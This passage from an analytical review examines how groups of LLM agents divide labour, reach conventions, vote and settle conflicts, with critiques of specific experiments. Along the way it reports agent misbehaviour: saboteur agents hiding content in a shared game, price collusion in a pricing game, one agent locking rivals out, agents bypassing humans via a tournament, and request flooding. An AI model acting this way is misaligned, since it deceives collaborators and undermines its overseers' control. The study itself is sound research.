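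Dochkina concludes that designers should stop assigning roles to agents, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of assigning roles. Agents in the fixed order chose their own roles and also read one another's finished work, while agents under the coordinator had assigned roles and worked in parallel, so they couldn't see what the others were producing.

The pilot helps to separate the effect of choosing roles freely from the effect of reading earlier work. Under Broadcast and Shared, agents chose their own roles but could not see finished work, and they scored well below the groups with a coordinator. At least for GPT-4.1-mini, free choice alone was worse than assignment. Most of the benefit probably came from reading earlier work, which is also Dochkina's explanation. The agents could do this because the experimenter had imposed an order on them. The drawback of this order is that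 16 agents must take 16 turns one after another.

Another comparison gave eight agents either fixed roles or a free choice of role, without the fixed speaking order. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored slightly higher with free choice (0.594) than with fixed roles (0.574), while GLM-5 scored lower with free choice (0.519 against 0.574). Dochkina infers that models below some threshold of ability do better under a rigid structure.

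Results from two models are weak evidence for a threshold, and GLM-5 does not fully fit it. It gained 12 per cent from choosing its own roles when it worked in a fixed order, so it seems to have needed the order more than the assigned roles. According to the paper, models below the threshold also sit out too often, but GLM-5 did so only 0.8 per cent of the time. A weaker model may be worse at predicting what other agents will do when it cannot see their work.

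### Forty-five agents looking for software flaws

In Dochkina's experiment, agents had little to carry from one task to the next. In August 2026, Anthropic described a longer search in which agents could build up tools and knowledge. It gave 45 agents the same prompt to find security flaws in 15 open-source projects. Each agent had its own virtual machine, and all of them shared a forum. The prompt also asked the agents to review one another's findings, and a separate agent made the final decision on whether each reported flaw was new and valid.

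The agents built their own tools and came to specialise in particular types of flaw. Anthropic's description of the prompt includes no instruction to do so. Context and tools could explain this without reference to human job titles, since an agent that has built a tool for finding one type of flaw can more easily find more of that type. But the account of this specialisation is a single sentence that omits details such as what share of each agent's findings belonged to one type, so we do not know how strong the specialisation was or how long it lasted.

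It is also hard to tell whether this helped. With the model Mythos Preview, the swarm found 266 flaws and agents working independently found 21, but the swarm used 27 million tokens and the independent agents used 6.5 million. The swarm therefore found about 9.9 flaws per million tokens, and the independent agents found 3.2. Anthropic had told the independent agents to look in each project's core directories, and roughly half of the flaws the swarm found were outside them. Excluding those, the swarm found about five per million tokens, and Anthropic considers the two methods comparable.

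The independent agents also had a division of labour, because Anthropic had assigned each of them a different section of the code in advance. The agents in the swarm divided the work as they went along. Each approach found flaws that the other missed. The swarm found only 12 of the 21 flaws that the independent agents found, despite having about four times the budget.

The choice of model also mattered a great deal. A swarm of Opus 4.8 agents found only 41 flaws, even with a forum and the freedom to specialise.

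### Swarms that divided a game by file

When agents search for flaws, one agent's failure does not stop the others from succeeding. Anthropic's game-building swarms are a harder test because the parts of a game have to fit together. The experiment used five models and swarms of 10 to 80 agents working on a shared codebase.

The swarms' prompts ranged from a general instruction to form teams to an appointed chief executive, and the choice of prompt made little difference to the games. This suggests that a more detailed organisation chart adds little to a general instruction. Every swarm was told to organise in some way, so the experiment cannot show what agents would do without any such instruction.

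One of Anthropic's two measures of coordination was the merge rate. An agent that wants to change the shared code submits a pull request, which is a package of proposed changes. The merge rate is the fraction of pull requests that had been merged into the main version of the code by the end of the run. A low rate often means that agents made conflicting changes and then abandoned them.

The second measure is code sharing, which captures how far an agent works on the same files as others. If s(f) is the share of file f that the agent wrote itself, its score is

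C = Σ s(f) × (1 − s(f)) / Σ s(f)

where the sums run over all the files it worked on. An agent that wrote every line of its files scores 0. One that wrote a tenth of each of several files scores 0.9. One that wrote the whole of one file and a fifth of another scores about 0.13.

Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 agents worked on common files, but in swarms of 80 they opened 876 and 980 pull requests, respectively, and left most of them unmerged. The newer Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of theirs, but they avoided conflicts by hardly working together. Their code-sharing scores show that the typical agent wrote nearly everything in its own files. Only Sonnet 5 combined a high merge rate with relatively high code sharing, and even its sharing was low in absolute terms.

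The Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents had a clear division of labour, judging by the files they edited, but this did not make them a team. Agents that keep to their own files avoid conflicting edits, but they still have to make sure that, for example, a game's shop and combat system treat a sword as the same object. Even the Sonnet 5 swarms built bad games, so none of these patterns was enough to produce a good one. Anthropic attributes much of this to poor taste in game design, which better coordination would not fix.

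All five models had the same task and prompts, so the models themselves must account for why some collided over shared files while others kept apart. The experiment does not show whether this difference arose in pretraining or later. The published measures average over the three prompts, so they do not show whether swarms with a chief executive divided their work differently.

### Specialists in simulated societies

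In two simulations of invented societies, agents that produced goods or gathered food reportedly specialised over much longer periods. In both, much of what the agents appeared to develop was already in the set-up.

In *Emergent Relational Order in LLM Agent Societies*, Ji, Chen and colleagues (2026) simulated a rural community of 18 agents for 30 rounds. Twelve agents belonged to two families of six, and the other six had no family. In each round, the agents made speeches, proposed how they and others might split their labour among three goods, and then chose their own split. The simulator pooled the goods within each community and distributed them according to the agents' preferences.

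Ji and colleagues report that stable specialisation emerged without central coordination. Their evidence is a score called lock-in, which reached 0.972 when all agents began with equal skills. It reached 0.985 when each family, and the agents without one, began with an advantage in a different good. Lock-in is the cosine similarity between two lists of numbers a and b that describe an agent:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

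The result is 1 when the two lists have the same proportions. One appendix compares the agent's skills with its preferences among the goods, and another compares its skills with its division of labour.

Under either definition, the score compares an agent only with itself. If each of the 18 agents were equally skilled at making all three goods and split its time equally among them, each would have a perfect lock-in between skills and labour, even though the community would have no division of labour. The definition that uses preferences has the same problem, because an agent scores highly if it has become good at making what it wants to consume, which it could do living alone.

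A rule in the simulator also raises the score. In each round, an agent's skill in a good grows by the share of labour it spent on that good. A simple script can therefore match the reported result without a language model or any contact with other agents. If the script starts with skills of 2, 2 and 2 and always divides its labour 60, 30 and 10 per cent, its skills reach 20, 11 and 5 after 30 rounds, and the lock-in between its skills and its labour rises from 0.85 to 0.997.

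Ji and colleagues tested whether lock-in depended on the social part of their design by removing the modules that had agents interpret one another's actions, judge them morally and track relationships. With DeepSeek-V3, lock-in was 0.971 in the full version and 0.979 in the reduced one. They infer that specialisation is largely native to language models, but the learning rule explains the result equally well.

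The reduced version did change how agents dealt with one another. Agents addressed 86 per cent of their proposals to themselves, up from 56 per cent in the full version. The average authority score, which measures how closely an agent's proposals match what the others then do, fell by 70 per cent. In the full version, agents that made more proposals had far higher authority scores, partly because an agent that makes no proposals to others automatically scores zero.

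Ji and colleagues also describe a division of political work. Agents they call hawks set the agenda, doves smoothed relations, and elders turned long discussions into a concrete plan. If particular agents kept to these roles, they would really differ in behaviour, but the evidence for each role is two or three quoted speeches.

*TerraLingua* (2026), from Cognizant's AI laboratory and the University of Texas at Austin, describes a harsher world, a grid where food was usually scarce and no agent lived longer than 100 steps. Each run began with 20 agents, who could have offspring and leave written notes that others could read, change or destroy. The standard prompt stated that the agents had no set goal and suggested exploring, surviving, cooperating, competing or fighting.

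The set-up also made the agents different from the start. Each had a list of personality traits, including openness, conscientiousness and dominance, and passed them on to its offspring with random changes. Some agents wrote guides that based roles on these traits. One guide suggested that agents high in openness explore unknown areas, those high in neuroticism look after safety, and conscientious ones improve the routes. The agents devised these roles themselves, using differences the experimenters had supplied. The traits cannot be the whole explanation, because *TerraLingua* reports high specialisation even in runs without personalities.

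The researchers had Claude models read the agents' logs and label patterns such as "division of labour", meaning complementary and stable roles. This label was least common, at 0.213 per community, in runs where agents could write notes but not read them. That result fits the idea that a written record keeps roles going. Most agents had only a short memory text of their own, and all of them soon died, so a role was unlikely to outlast its holder unless somebody wrote it down. But agents that could not read notes also formed more communities, and more loosely connected ones, which may itself have made stable roles less likely.

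A model that labels logs may also treat a plan as something the agents carried out. At step 127 of one run, an agent posted a note dividing the map into zones to avoid congestion, with north for y above 2, east for x above 1, and similar limits for south and west. *TerraLingua* presents the note as an example of the artifacts that guided collective action. But the simulator gives each agent coordinates relative to its own position, so every agent is always at (0, 0). The limits therefore marked out no fixed zones, and every agent was always outside all of them. At most, the note could have sent agents in different directions, and only a record of their movements could show whether it did.

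## Committees, votes, rules and queues

Agents can divide up work without agreeing on anything, because each can take whatever the others have left. Other choices have to be the same for everyone. Agents writing a program together need one name for each function, and a team that can pursue only one goal this week has to agree on which one. People often settle such choices by habit, as when they drive on the left because everyone else does. Where no habit exists, they may meet and vote. Groups of agents use both methods, though a group that only shares a habit is not a committee.

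### Agreement without a vote

*Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2025) tested whether agents could settle on a shared name without knowing they belonged to a group. It used the naming game, which researchers had already tried on people. In each run, 24 copies of one model met repeatedly in random pairs. Each agent in a pair picked one of ten letters without seeing the other's choice. If the letters matched, both gained 100 points, and if not, both lost 50. The prompt told each agent to maximise its own points and listed its last five meetings, but did not mention a wider population.

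Two agents that pick at random match one time in ten, so each loses an average of 35 points per meeting:

0.1 × 100 − 0.9 × 50 = −35

Once every agent uses the same letter, each gains 100 points at every meeting. No agent can see how close the group is to agreement, and the agents get no bonus for reaching it.

Groups of agents came to share one letter with all four models. Llama 3, Llama 3.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet groups did so by about the fifteenth round, while Llama 2 groups took longer. Groups of 200 agents also agreed. In a version with only two letters, Q and M, agents whose first choice matched their partner's kept that letter 99.4 per cent of the time, and agents whose first choice did not match switched 97.3 per cent of the time. A letter that happens to be slightly more common produces more matches, so more agents keep it and it becomes more common still.

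Which letter a group adopted depended partly on chance and partly on a small bias that emerged as the agents interacted. Llama 3.1 agents with no history chose M 50.8 per cent of the time, which is statistically indistinguishable from an even split. By their third meeting they chose it 56.3 per cent of the time, because they reacted differently to mirror-image histories. An agent that had played M while its partner played Q, and then Q while its partner played M, chose M next 84.8 per cent of the time. With the letters reversed, it chose Q only 45.1 per cent of the time. A researcher who tested only an agent's first choice would miss this bias.

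A follow-up, *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2026), used pairs of words with social meaning. The groups ranged from two agents to a million, according to Quadir, who described the study for City St George's, University of London. Larger groups were more predictable, but the size needed for a nearly certain outcome ranged from two agents to about ten thousand, depending on the model and the words. Groups could also settle on the word that their members had not preferred when tested alone. Individual Llama agents preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more tended to converge on "gay".

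Ashery and colleagues also tried to overturn conventions by adding agents scripted to always use the other letter. In one case with Llama 3, scripted agents making up 2 per cent of the population were enough, while one case with Llama 2 required 67 per cent. Llama 3.1 groups abandoned their less favoured letter even without scripted agents.

None of this requires much knowledge of human institutions. A minimal mathematical model, in which the players have a memory but no language, follows much the same path to agreement as the agents did. Ashery and colleagues also found the effect in models without fine-tuning, so post-training does not seem to be necessary. The task-demand explanation accounts well for this simple kind of agreement, because the experimenters supplied a reward for matching and a record of past meetings, and almost any learner with both would end up with a convention.

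### Majority force

In *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024) removed the reward and the memory. Their agents began evenly split between two meaningless labels, such as k and z. At each step, the program picked one agent at random, showed it a list of all the other agents with the label each currently supported, and asked which label it wanted to support. The main prompt called the others "friends" but contained no request for agreement.

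The researchers measured the state of the group as

m = (N₊ − N₋) / N

where N₊ and N₋ are the numbers of agents that support each label and N is the size of the group. If everyone supports the first label, m is 1, and if the group is evenly split, m is 0. They found that the probability of an agent choosing the first label was close to

P(m) = ½ [tanh(βm) + 1]

Here tanh is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1. The single parameter β, which De Marzo and colleagues call the majority force, describes how strongly an agent follows the majority. At β = 0 the agent chooses either option with equal probability, and at very large values it always sides with the majority.

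The value β = 1 is the threshold above which a slight majority grows. Suppose that 60 per cent of the agents support the first label, so that m = 0.2. If β is 0.5, an agent that updates will choose that label with a probability of 55 per cent, so the majority shrinks. If β is 2, the probability is 69 per cent, so the majority grows. At β = 1, it is almost exactly 60 per cent, so the majority stays about the same size.

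A lasting majority still falls short of consensus. At β = 1.5, a large group settles at about 93 per cent on one side. Full agreement within a reasonable time requires roughly

β > ½ log N

where log is the natural logarithm. In a group that is close to unanimous, each agent that updates strays with a probability of about e^(−2β). If every agent updates once, about N × e^(−2β) of them stray, and the threshold is the point where this number equals one. It comes to about 2.0 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000.

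Larger groups therefore need a stronger majority force, but in most of the models β became weaker as the group grew. Full agreement became practically unreachable above about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was still well above the threshold at 1,000 agents, the largest size tested. These are all old models, and the same limits may not hold for current ones. In ScienceAlert's *1000 AI agents started agreeing without anyone telling them to*, De Marzo says that every model followed the same law, but in the preprint GPT-3.5 Turbo was an exception because it sometimes went against small majorities.

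Researchers disagree about why β falls. *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (2026) attributes it to perception, because agents recognised a three-to-one majority at every group size but became worse at detecting a narrow majority as the list grew longer. De Marzo and colleagues had found that longer lists made no major difference when they asked models only to count, and concluded that the decline had to do with the social side of the task. The two findings may be compatible, since a model that can count when asked to may rely on a rough impression when asked only for an opinion. An easy test would be to print the tally above the list, which should stop β from falling if perception is the problem.

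This experiment is limited evidence about how committees would behave. De Marzo told ScienceAlert that the results show only that "a basic ingredient is in place". When the labels were "yes" and "no", the models preferred "yes" so strongly that the formula no longer fitted, even though the researchers kept swapping the labels to cancel out such preferences. Most committees vote on proposals that mean something, so a similar bias could push them towards approval. Following the majority also adds no information to a decision, and in Anthropic's experiments groups often missed the right answer when individual members held the decisive facts.

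### How agents ran an election

The AI Village is a better place to look for formal procedures. It is a long-running project of AI Digest, a group that tracks what AI can do. Kozobarich's *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* describes it as closer to a field site than a controlled experiment. The agents are built on models from several developers. Each has a computer and a memory file, and they share a group chat. The project has grown from four agents running two hours a day to 27 running eight hours a day. Its human organisers set most of the goals.

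In AI Digest's *Elect a village leader. They choose this week’s goal!*, the organisers told the agents to elect a leader, who would choose the week's goal. Several agents proposed procedures and candidates, and GPT-5 drew up a timetable and an online ballot but never published the ballot. Fifty minutes after the deadline, the agents switched to approval voting in the chat, in which each voter may approve several candidates. DeepSeek-V3.2, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro tied with nine approvals each. The agents then held a runoff, and DeepSeek won seven of the eight votes.

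The agents acted on the election result. DeepSeek chose to make a work of interactive fiction, and the rest of the Village spent several days building and repairing it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had just lost the runoff, created an archive for the project. When a banner the next day still carried the instruction to elect a leader, GPT-5.1 ruled that DeepSeek's term lasted a week, and the agents continued the work. This group counts as a committee because a losing candidate acted on the outcome. The details come from a summary by Claude Sonnet 4.5, and AI Digest warns that it may contain mistakes.

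The organisers asked for an election, but the agents chose the procedure themselves. They had to resolve a tie somehow, and could have drawn lots or let three leaders share the job. Instead they chose a runoff and a fixed term of office, as one would expect from models trained on a great deal of text about elections. Both choices are also simple and sensible, so this one case doesn't show whether the agents worked out the procedure or reproduced it from their training data.

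### Votes to expel

In March 2026, AI Digest had the Village build a role-playing game while some of its members tried to spoil it. Each agent privately rolled a die every morning, and any that rolled a one spent the day trying to slip references to eggs into the game. The organisers set out the procedure for dealing with suspects in their opening message, reproduced in AI Digest's *Develop a turn-based RPG together while voting out Easter Egg saboteurs!* (2026). An agent could call a meeting if three others agreed, up to a limit of four meetings a day. The agents had five minutes in each meeting to discuss and vote. An agent named by a majority had to leave the team until the next day, and nobody left if the vote was tied.

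The agents therefore did not invent the expulsion vote, but they could decide when to use it and on what evidence. The evidence was sometimes very weak. GPT-5 had technical problems on the first day and said little, which made the others suspicious. On the second day, DeepSeek-V3.2 claimed to have found the word "egg" encoded in the blank spaces of a script that GPT-5 had written. Tekofsky's *Can Agents Fool Each Other?* recounts that every other agent went along with DeepSeek and that they voted unanimously to expel GPT-5, which had never been a saboteur.

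In another case, the agents expelled an agent after a technical failure. The next day, an administrator told them that the failure had been real. They acknowledged this but let their vote stand. Under the rules the expelled agent could return the next day anyway, so the decision probably affected the record more than the game. One agent later wrote in its memory that the expelled agent had been "falsely claiming platform issues". According to Kozobarich, when several agents in the Village converge on an interpretation, they begin to treat their agreement as evidence. The majority force would have much the same effect, although nobody has measured it in the Village.

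The agents added rules that the opening message had not mentioned. They required two reviewers for every change to the code, and they built automatic scanners that looked for more than 45 forbidden words. When someone got round a scanner with a new word, they extended the list. Software teams commonly require two reviewers, so the agents may have taken the rule from human practice, but the game also gave them an obvious reason to check one another's work.

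AI Digest credits these checks with limiting successful egg references to two among more than 300 proposed changes. No second team played without such rules, so it is hard to know how much the checks helped. Several saboteurs gave themselves away, and two at first refused to sabotage the game, though both cooperated when they got another chance. The agents also repeatedly declared a perfect defence while one of the eggs was already in the game.

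### Procedures that keep growing

The Village's 2026 fundraiser for Doctors Without Borders is a clearer case of agents setting rules without being asked. By then only agents could post in the chat (AI Digest, *More capable AI, less money raised*, 2026), so no human could suggest a procedure there. The agents worried that people would not trust a campaign run by AI. They adopted the motto "Verify the rails, not the custodians" and put more work into making the campaign checkable than into finding donors. In an online update, Gemini 3.1 Pro (bot) (2026), one of the Village's agents, reported $115 from three supporters and linked to a machine-readable "state packet" that recorded the campaign's progress.

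The agents spent their effort on procedure when they needed donors, but the checking alone doesn't explain the small sum. They also had rules against contacting strangers and were reluctant to open social media accounts. AI Digest adds that humans were no longer helping in the chat and that a fundraiser run by AI had lost some of its novelty.

Andy Hall, a political scientist who studies multi-agent systems, had agents write a constitution to guide how they made policy recommendations. Kozobarich reports that it grew from 200 words to nearly 10,000, and that the agents spent more time debating their process than making policy, although they had incentives to focus on policy. They noticed the problem and warned against "becoming bogged down in process", but kept adding to the text.

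Hall had asked for a constitution, so its fiftyfold growth is more interesting than its existence. It may have grown because an agent can draft a clause in seconds, whereas a human committee has to find an evening to do it and its members get tired. Each clause may also look sensible on its own. But every agent that consults the constitution has to read all of it, which at 10,000 words is roughly 13,000 tokens each time. The text is likely to keep growing unless someone has the job of deleting clauses.

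Models may elaborate on whatever they are given, in which case a long constitution is weak evidence that they are particularly attached to rules. When the Village's organisers encouraged agents to think up tasks for human helpers, Gemini 2.5 suggested a scavenger hunt, and within five minutes the agents had expanded it into a worldwide project with buried time capsules, environmental sensors and an analytics dashboard.

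### Town halls and talk of government

In some simulations, the designers build in the institutions, as the company Emergence AI did in Emergence World in May 2026. According to Shaastra's *How AI agents' societies evolve* (2026), it created five parallel worlds, each with ten agents in assigned roles such as scientist or explorer. The agents could hold town hall meetings, use a currency and form governments. Their meetings therefore provide about as little evidence of spontaneous organisation as the compulsory election among the robots in *DynaHMRC*.

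Four of the worlds were identical except that each used a different model, and the fifth mixed agents from all four models. Society later broke down in every world but one. In one of the worlds where it did, the agents turned to crime, set fire to a virtual police station and died out. Being able to hold a town hall was evidently not enough to keep order. Each world was run only once, so it is hard to say how much of the difference came from the models and how much from chance.

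Agents' readiness to copy each other can help a convention spread, but it can also undo one. Deepak Akkil, who built the worlds, told Shaastra that behaviour spread by example. After one agent hugged another, the second tended to hug others within the next hour, and crime spread in the same way. Claude agents stayed honest in their own world but behaved differently in the mixed one.

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in January 2026, had no assigned roles. In *Agents in the Wild*, Zhang, Mei and colleagues (2026) analysed nine days of activity, during which 27,269 agents produced 137,485 posts and 345,580 comments. They report 99,952 mentions of governance and conclude that the agents spontaneously developed governance within days.

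The figure comes from a keyword search of every post and comment. If each mention came from a different post or comment, about a fifth of all posts and comments would contain one. But the search doesn't distinguish between an agent that proposes a rule, one that jokes about politics and one that repeats an advertisement. Such counts can be very misleading. In the same paper, more than half of all posts matched a search for words related to cryptocurrency, largely because one of the words was "molt", which is part of the site's name.

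Much of the activity was also not independent. Humans could not post directly, but they ran the agents that did. Posting peaked during North American and European business hours, so Zhang and colleagues infer that people were operating most agents interactively. About 13.7 per cent of the agents showed signs of belonging to coordinated groups, such as numbered variants of one name or identical posts. Fifty-one per cent of comments were exact duplicates of some template, and a single agent wrote 9 per cent of all comments. We can't tell from these figures what share of the governance talk came from human instructions, but they make the total a poor measure of what agents do when left alone.

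The structure of the conversations makes committees unlikely. Almost 89 per cent of comments replied directly to a post, and only 0.09 per cent were three or more levels below one. Just 4.1 per cent of the links between agents went both ways. Nearly half of the communities became inactive within an hour of their creation. Zhang and colleagues do not trace any proposal to a decision that other agents then respected.

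Moltbook's one working institution was a system, supplied by its builders, that let readers vote posts up or down. The highest-scoring post received 730,718 votes, about 27 times the number of agents in the data, so the votes can't each have been a different agent's considered opinion. Another post described a flaw in the voting system. There is no good evidence that the agents governed anything, although they did talk about government.

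### A queue that never formed

A queue requires less agreement than a constitution, because its members only have to agree on whose turn it is. In one of Anthropic's experiments, agents had to get jobs through a system that could handle only a limited number, and they had no other way to coordinate. They wrote programs that requested a place up to 30 times a second. In one run, the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117 jobs.

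Each agent had a reason to behave like this, at least if more requests meant a better chance. Suppose that ten agents send requests at the same rate and the system picks among the requests at random. Each agent gets a tenth of the places. If one of them doubles its rate, it gets

2 / (2 + 9) ≈ 18 per cent

and the rest get about 9 per cent each. So the others speed up as well. When all ten have doubled their rates, everyone is back at a tenth and the system has twice as many requests to deal with. The numbers are invented, but the logic is the familiar one of a crowd at a door. It does not depend on anything the models read, and copies of one model are particularly likely to think of the same trick at the same moment.

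Unlike the agents in the job system, the groundwater team had a two-minute limit on submissions, so an agent could not gain by hurrying, and a forum where agent 2 could write down who should try what. Either difference might explain why that team formed a queue while the job system filled up with requests. Anthropic suggests a central forum where agents can agree on protocols as a possible remedy, but says its success would depend on the prompts and the model's tendency to collaborate.

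Designers can also supply a way of sharing out turns. The Kempner Institute's *Building an Economy of AI Minds* describes a system in which agents bid virtual money for the chance to act, and earn or lose money depending on what they contribute. An agent that bids for every turn will run out of money unless its work earns enough to cover its bids. The resulting order comes from the market the researchers built.

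### Truces between agents with incompatible orders

In an Anthropic experiment, three copies of a model were each told to rewrite the same program in a different language. They were in a harder position than agents that can take turns, because at most one could get what it wanted. Anthropic ran the experiment 120 times with each model, for up to four hours a run, and sorted the runs by how the conflict ended. Some ended in a truce, in which all three agents accepted a settlement. In others, one agent locked the others out or all but one gave up, and in some the conflict never ended.

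Most Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 runs ended by force or without a settlement, while most Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview runs reached a settlement within two hours. Nearly every Mythos 5 run ended in a truce, but not always quickly. In some Mythos runs, one agent locked the others out, then reversed this and negotiated. Anthropic therefore warns against assuming that more capable models will cooperate, since they can also take control faster.

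The agents had no forum for negotiating, so they left messages on the shared machine, in text files and in the notes attached to code changes. In many of the successful runs, they explained that they had conflicting instructions, apologised for interfering with one another's work, cleaned up after themselves and asked for a human to step in.

Calling a human was arguably the best outcome, because only the people who gave the orders could decide which order mattered. In some Mythos 5 runs, the agents bypassed those people by holding a tournament. The losers accepted the result, but whether the tournament helped depends on whose interests one considers.

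### When rules appear

The elections and expulsions in the Village began when a human asked for them in a message. Agents made less formal rules without being asked. They introduced two reviewers, checks on a fundraiser and truces, and on the July message board they developed the HOLD and VETO norms. In each of these cases, agents could leave messages where the others would find them. The queue probably failed because its agents had no way to leave such messages.

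Two more of Anthropic's experiments show that this explanation is incomplete. In a pricing game, three to eight agents sold goods that cost them all the same, and each tried to maximise its own profit. When they had a private channel, they explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When Anthropic removed every direct channel, the agents still matched one another's prices to the penny, because a public board listed them. Agents may therefore be able to follow a common rule without exchanging messages, as long as each can see what the others do. If an agent undercuts its rivals on a public board, they can see it at once and respond in the next round. Nothing in Anthropic's account of the job system suggests that an agent could tell who was sending too many requests, or respond to a rival's restraint by holding back too.

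Agents that can talk to each other may still fail to cooperate. Anthropic had agents play repeated rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better in any one round by defecting, but everyone does worse if all defect than if all cooperate. Although the agents could communicate, they all adopted the same strategy and defected at the same time. Copies of a model tend to reason alike, which makes an agreement easy to reach but may also make it fragile. If one copy finds a reason to break the agreement in a particular round, the others are likely to find it in the same round.

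In the conflict experiment, some models fought to the end and others almost always made peace. Every model had the same machine and the same incompatible orders, so the difference must come from the models themselves, not from what agents could see or where they could write. The models differ in both pretraining and post-training, and Anthropic did not vary the two separately.

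## The argument that the organisation comes from human text

Since different models behave differently with the same machine and the same orders, some of the explanation must lie in their training. The inheritance argument attributes the way agents organise to pretraining, the stage at which a model learns to predict mostly human writing. It has five premises:

1. Human writing is full of people organising, in minutes, email threads, forums, code reviews and fiction.
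2. A model that learns to predict such writing learns who tends to say what to whom.
3. A channel shared by agents resembles these documents, so organising is a likely way for a model to continue the text.
4. An agent that continues the text also acts. Its message enters the other agents' contexts and makes the next organising step likelier.
5. Post-training leaves the pattern in place.

The conclusion needs all five. If premise 3 is false, for example, a model could know exactly how committees work and never form one.

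### What the text contains

Few people would dispute premise 1. A code review records a proposal, an objection, a revision and an approval, and many novels have plots that depend on who obeys whom. Even a small share of such documents would amount to a lot of text. If they supplied one token in ten thousand (an invented figure), a corpus of a trillion tokens would contain 100 million tokens of them.

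Human writing describes almost every kind of group behaviour, including ignored emails, leaderless crowds and meetings that reach no decision. The argument could therefore explain agents that ignore one another as easily as agents that elect a leader. It becomes testable only when it predicts which forms of organisation agents will prefer, or details of their behaviour that the task doesn't require.

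One such prediction is that agents that learned to organise from documents should be more formal than human groups of the same size, because written records leave out much of how groups informally make decisions. Minutes, for example, record the motion and the vote but usually omit the informal conversation that settled the matter. The constitution that grew to nearly 10,000 words fits this prediction, although agents might have produced it anyway because they don't get tired of drafting.

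### What prediction teaches

During pretraining, each token costs the model

cost = −log P(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

where xₜ is the token that really came next. This is the training formula given earlier, for a single token and with the sign reversed, so training lowers it.

The formula doesn't mention speakers, but a model can lower its cost by working out who is speaking. For an ideal predictor, the probability of the next token is

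P(next token) = Σₖ P(speaker k) × P(next token | speaker k)

where every probability also depends on the text so far. Suppose that some minutes contain the words "Any objections?" and that the next line begins with "Carried". A chair would begin that way 60 per cent of the time and an ordinary member 10 per cent. A model that thinks either is equally likely to be speaking gives "Carried" a probability of 35 per cent and pays a cost of 1.05. A model that has worked out that the chair is speaking gives it 60 per cent and pays 0.51. The numbers are invented, but training repeats this kind of correction a vast number of times.

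*Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) demonstrated the effect on a small scale. Andreas trained a small neural network to predict the text of an invented encyclopedia with three types of author. Two types each believed a different set of statements, and the third believed both sets, including the contradictions between them. Each of the 10,000 articles listed ten statements by a single unnamed author. The network learned to distinguish the types, and a simple classifier could identify the author's type from the network's internal state halfway through an article with 98 per cent accuracy. That state also influenced what the network wrote. When Andreas started the network in the average state for one type, it produced that type's statements 89 per cent of the time.

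Each of these articles had a single author, but organising happens between people. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, argue that predicting how a forum discussion continues requires simulating its participants, including their goals and dispositions. In their example, a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that had only been through pretraining continued a story in which Linda wanted a reference from David for a senior job that he secretly wanted himself. The model had David write a lukewarm reference, which ruined her chances.

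The model evidently kept track of two people with conflicting aims, but the text was a story with one narrator. For a long thread with many participants, premise 2 rests mainly on what accurate prediction would require, but a model can predict some of the text from shallower cues, such as the fact that "thanks" often follows "done". Researchers could test the premise more directly by checking whether a model's internal state, partway through a real project thread, records who has taken which job.

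### Whether a channel looks like a meeting

What a model writes depends heavily on the kind of document its context resembles. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the words "Please write me a poem about cats" without the usual conversation formatting. The model continued the text as part of a Jupyter notebook, a file programmers use for code and notes, instead of writing a poem. Premise 3 relies on the same sensitivity. A board with signed posts and replies looks like a forum, so the model's next message should look like a forum post.

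Most of an agent's context, though, resembles a programmer's log of commands and their results rather than a forum, and it contains no thread to continue until the agent opens the message board. Experiments by Eichhorn and colleagues also count against a strong version of the premise, since several models stayed silent when they had a message board and no agent tried to communicate through an empty shared folder.

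A weaker version of the argument is still possible, in which agents write to each other when their situation resembles a conversation. A signed request for data resembles one more than an empty folder does. When the researchers put such a request in the folder, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra wrote messages in every run in which they had four or eight tests per function. But the agents also learned from the request that another agent existed and wanted to trade data, which any capable reasoner could use. An experiment could separate these explanations by stating the same facts in the agents' instructions and leaving the folder empty. If resemblance to a conversation matters, agents should write more messages when given the signed request than when given only the facts.

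Resemblance also can't explain why agents' interest in the board varied with their circumstances. When all of Sol's agents had the same functions, 46 per cent of them read messages from peers if they had 4 tests per function, 80 per cent if they had 16, and 46 per cent if they had 32. The announcement of the board was the same each time. The agents seem to have responded to how much they needed the information and what they could do with it, as the task-demand explanation would predict.

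A model may treat the board as a familiar kind of document without treating it as a meeting. In the main comparison, assertions made up 92 per cent of the parts of Fable 5.1's messages and 94 per cent of the parts of Gemini 3.8 Flash's. Neither model requested information or answered a request. They used the board as a noticeboard, which is also a human format but doesn't need a leader or a vote.

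### When the continuation is an act

An agent that posts "I'll coordinate" changes what its peers will read, whereas the same words in a story written by a model are only dialogue. *Evolving AI Collectives Enhance Human Diversity and Enable Self-Regulation* (Lai, Potter and colleagues, 2024) describes agents as "programming" one another in this way, because language steers language models.

Researchers put ten copies of Claude 2.1 in a simulated cocktail party for 30 rounds, without assigned roles, relationships or aims. In each round, the agents could invite one another to talk, accept or refuse invitations, and leave conversations. They increasingly chose familiar partners and settled into clusters. Pairs that talked more than five times moved towards subjects further from the group's average, while pairs that talked less often moved closer to it. Results with Claude 3 Opus were consistent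 with these findings.

Lai and colleagues suggest that the agents may have been imitating homophily, people's tendency to associate with others like themselves. But the agents were copies of one model, so at the start they were all equally alike. Familiarity may be enough to explain the clusters, since an agent with a record of a good conversation with agent 3 has a reason to invite agent 3 again. The experiment is better evidence for the feedback in premise 4, in which early conversations shape later ones, than for a human source of the pattern. The agents also formed social circles, which need no leader or rules.

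Copies of a model can look coordinated without influencing one another. *Emergence, Asymmetry, and Value in AI Networks* (2026) raises this problem about its own experiments, in which all the agents ran on one model with different prompts. One agent may easily predict another's output because both draw on the same learned distribution, even if no signal passed between them. The 18 agents that chose the same branch name in Anthropic's experiment agreed in this way.

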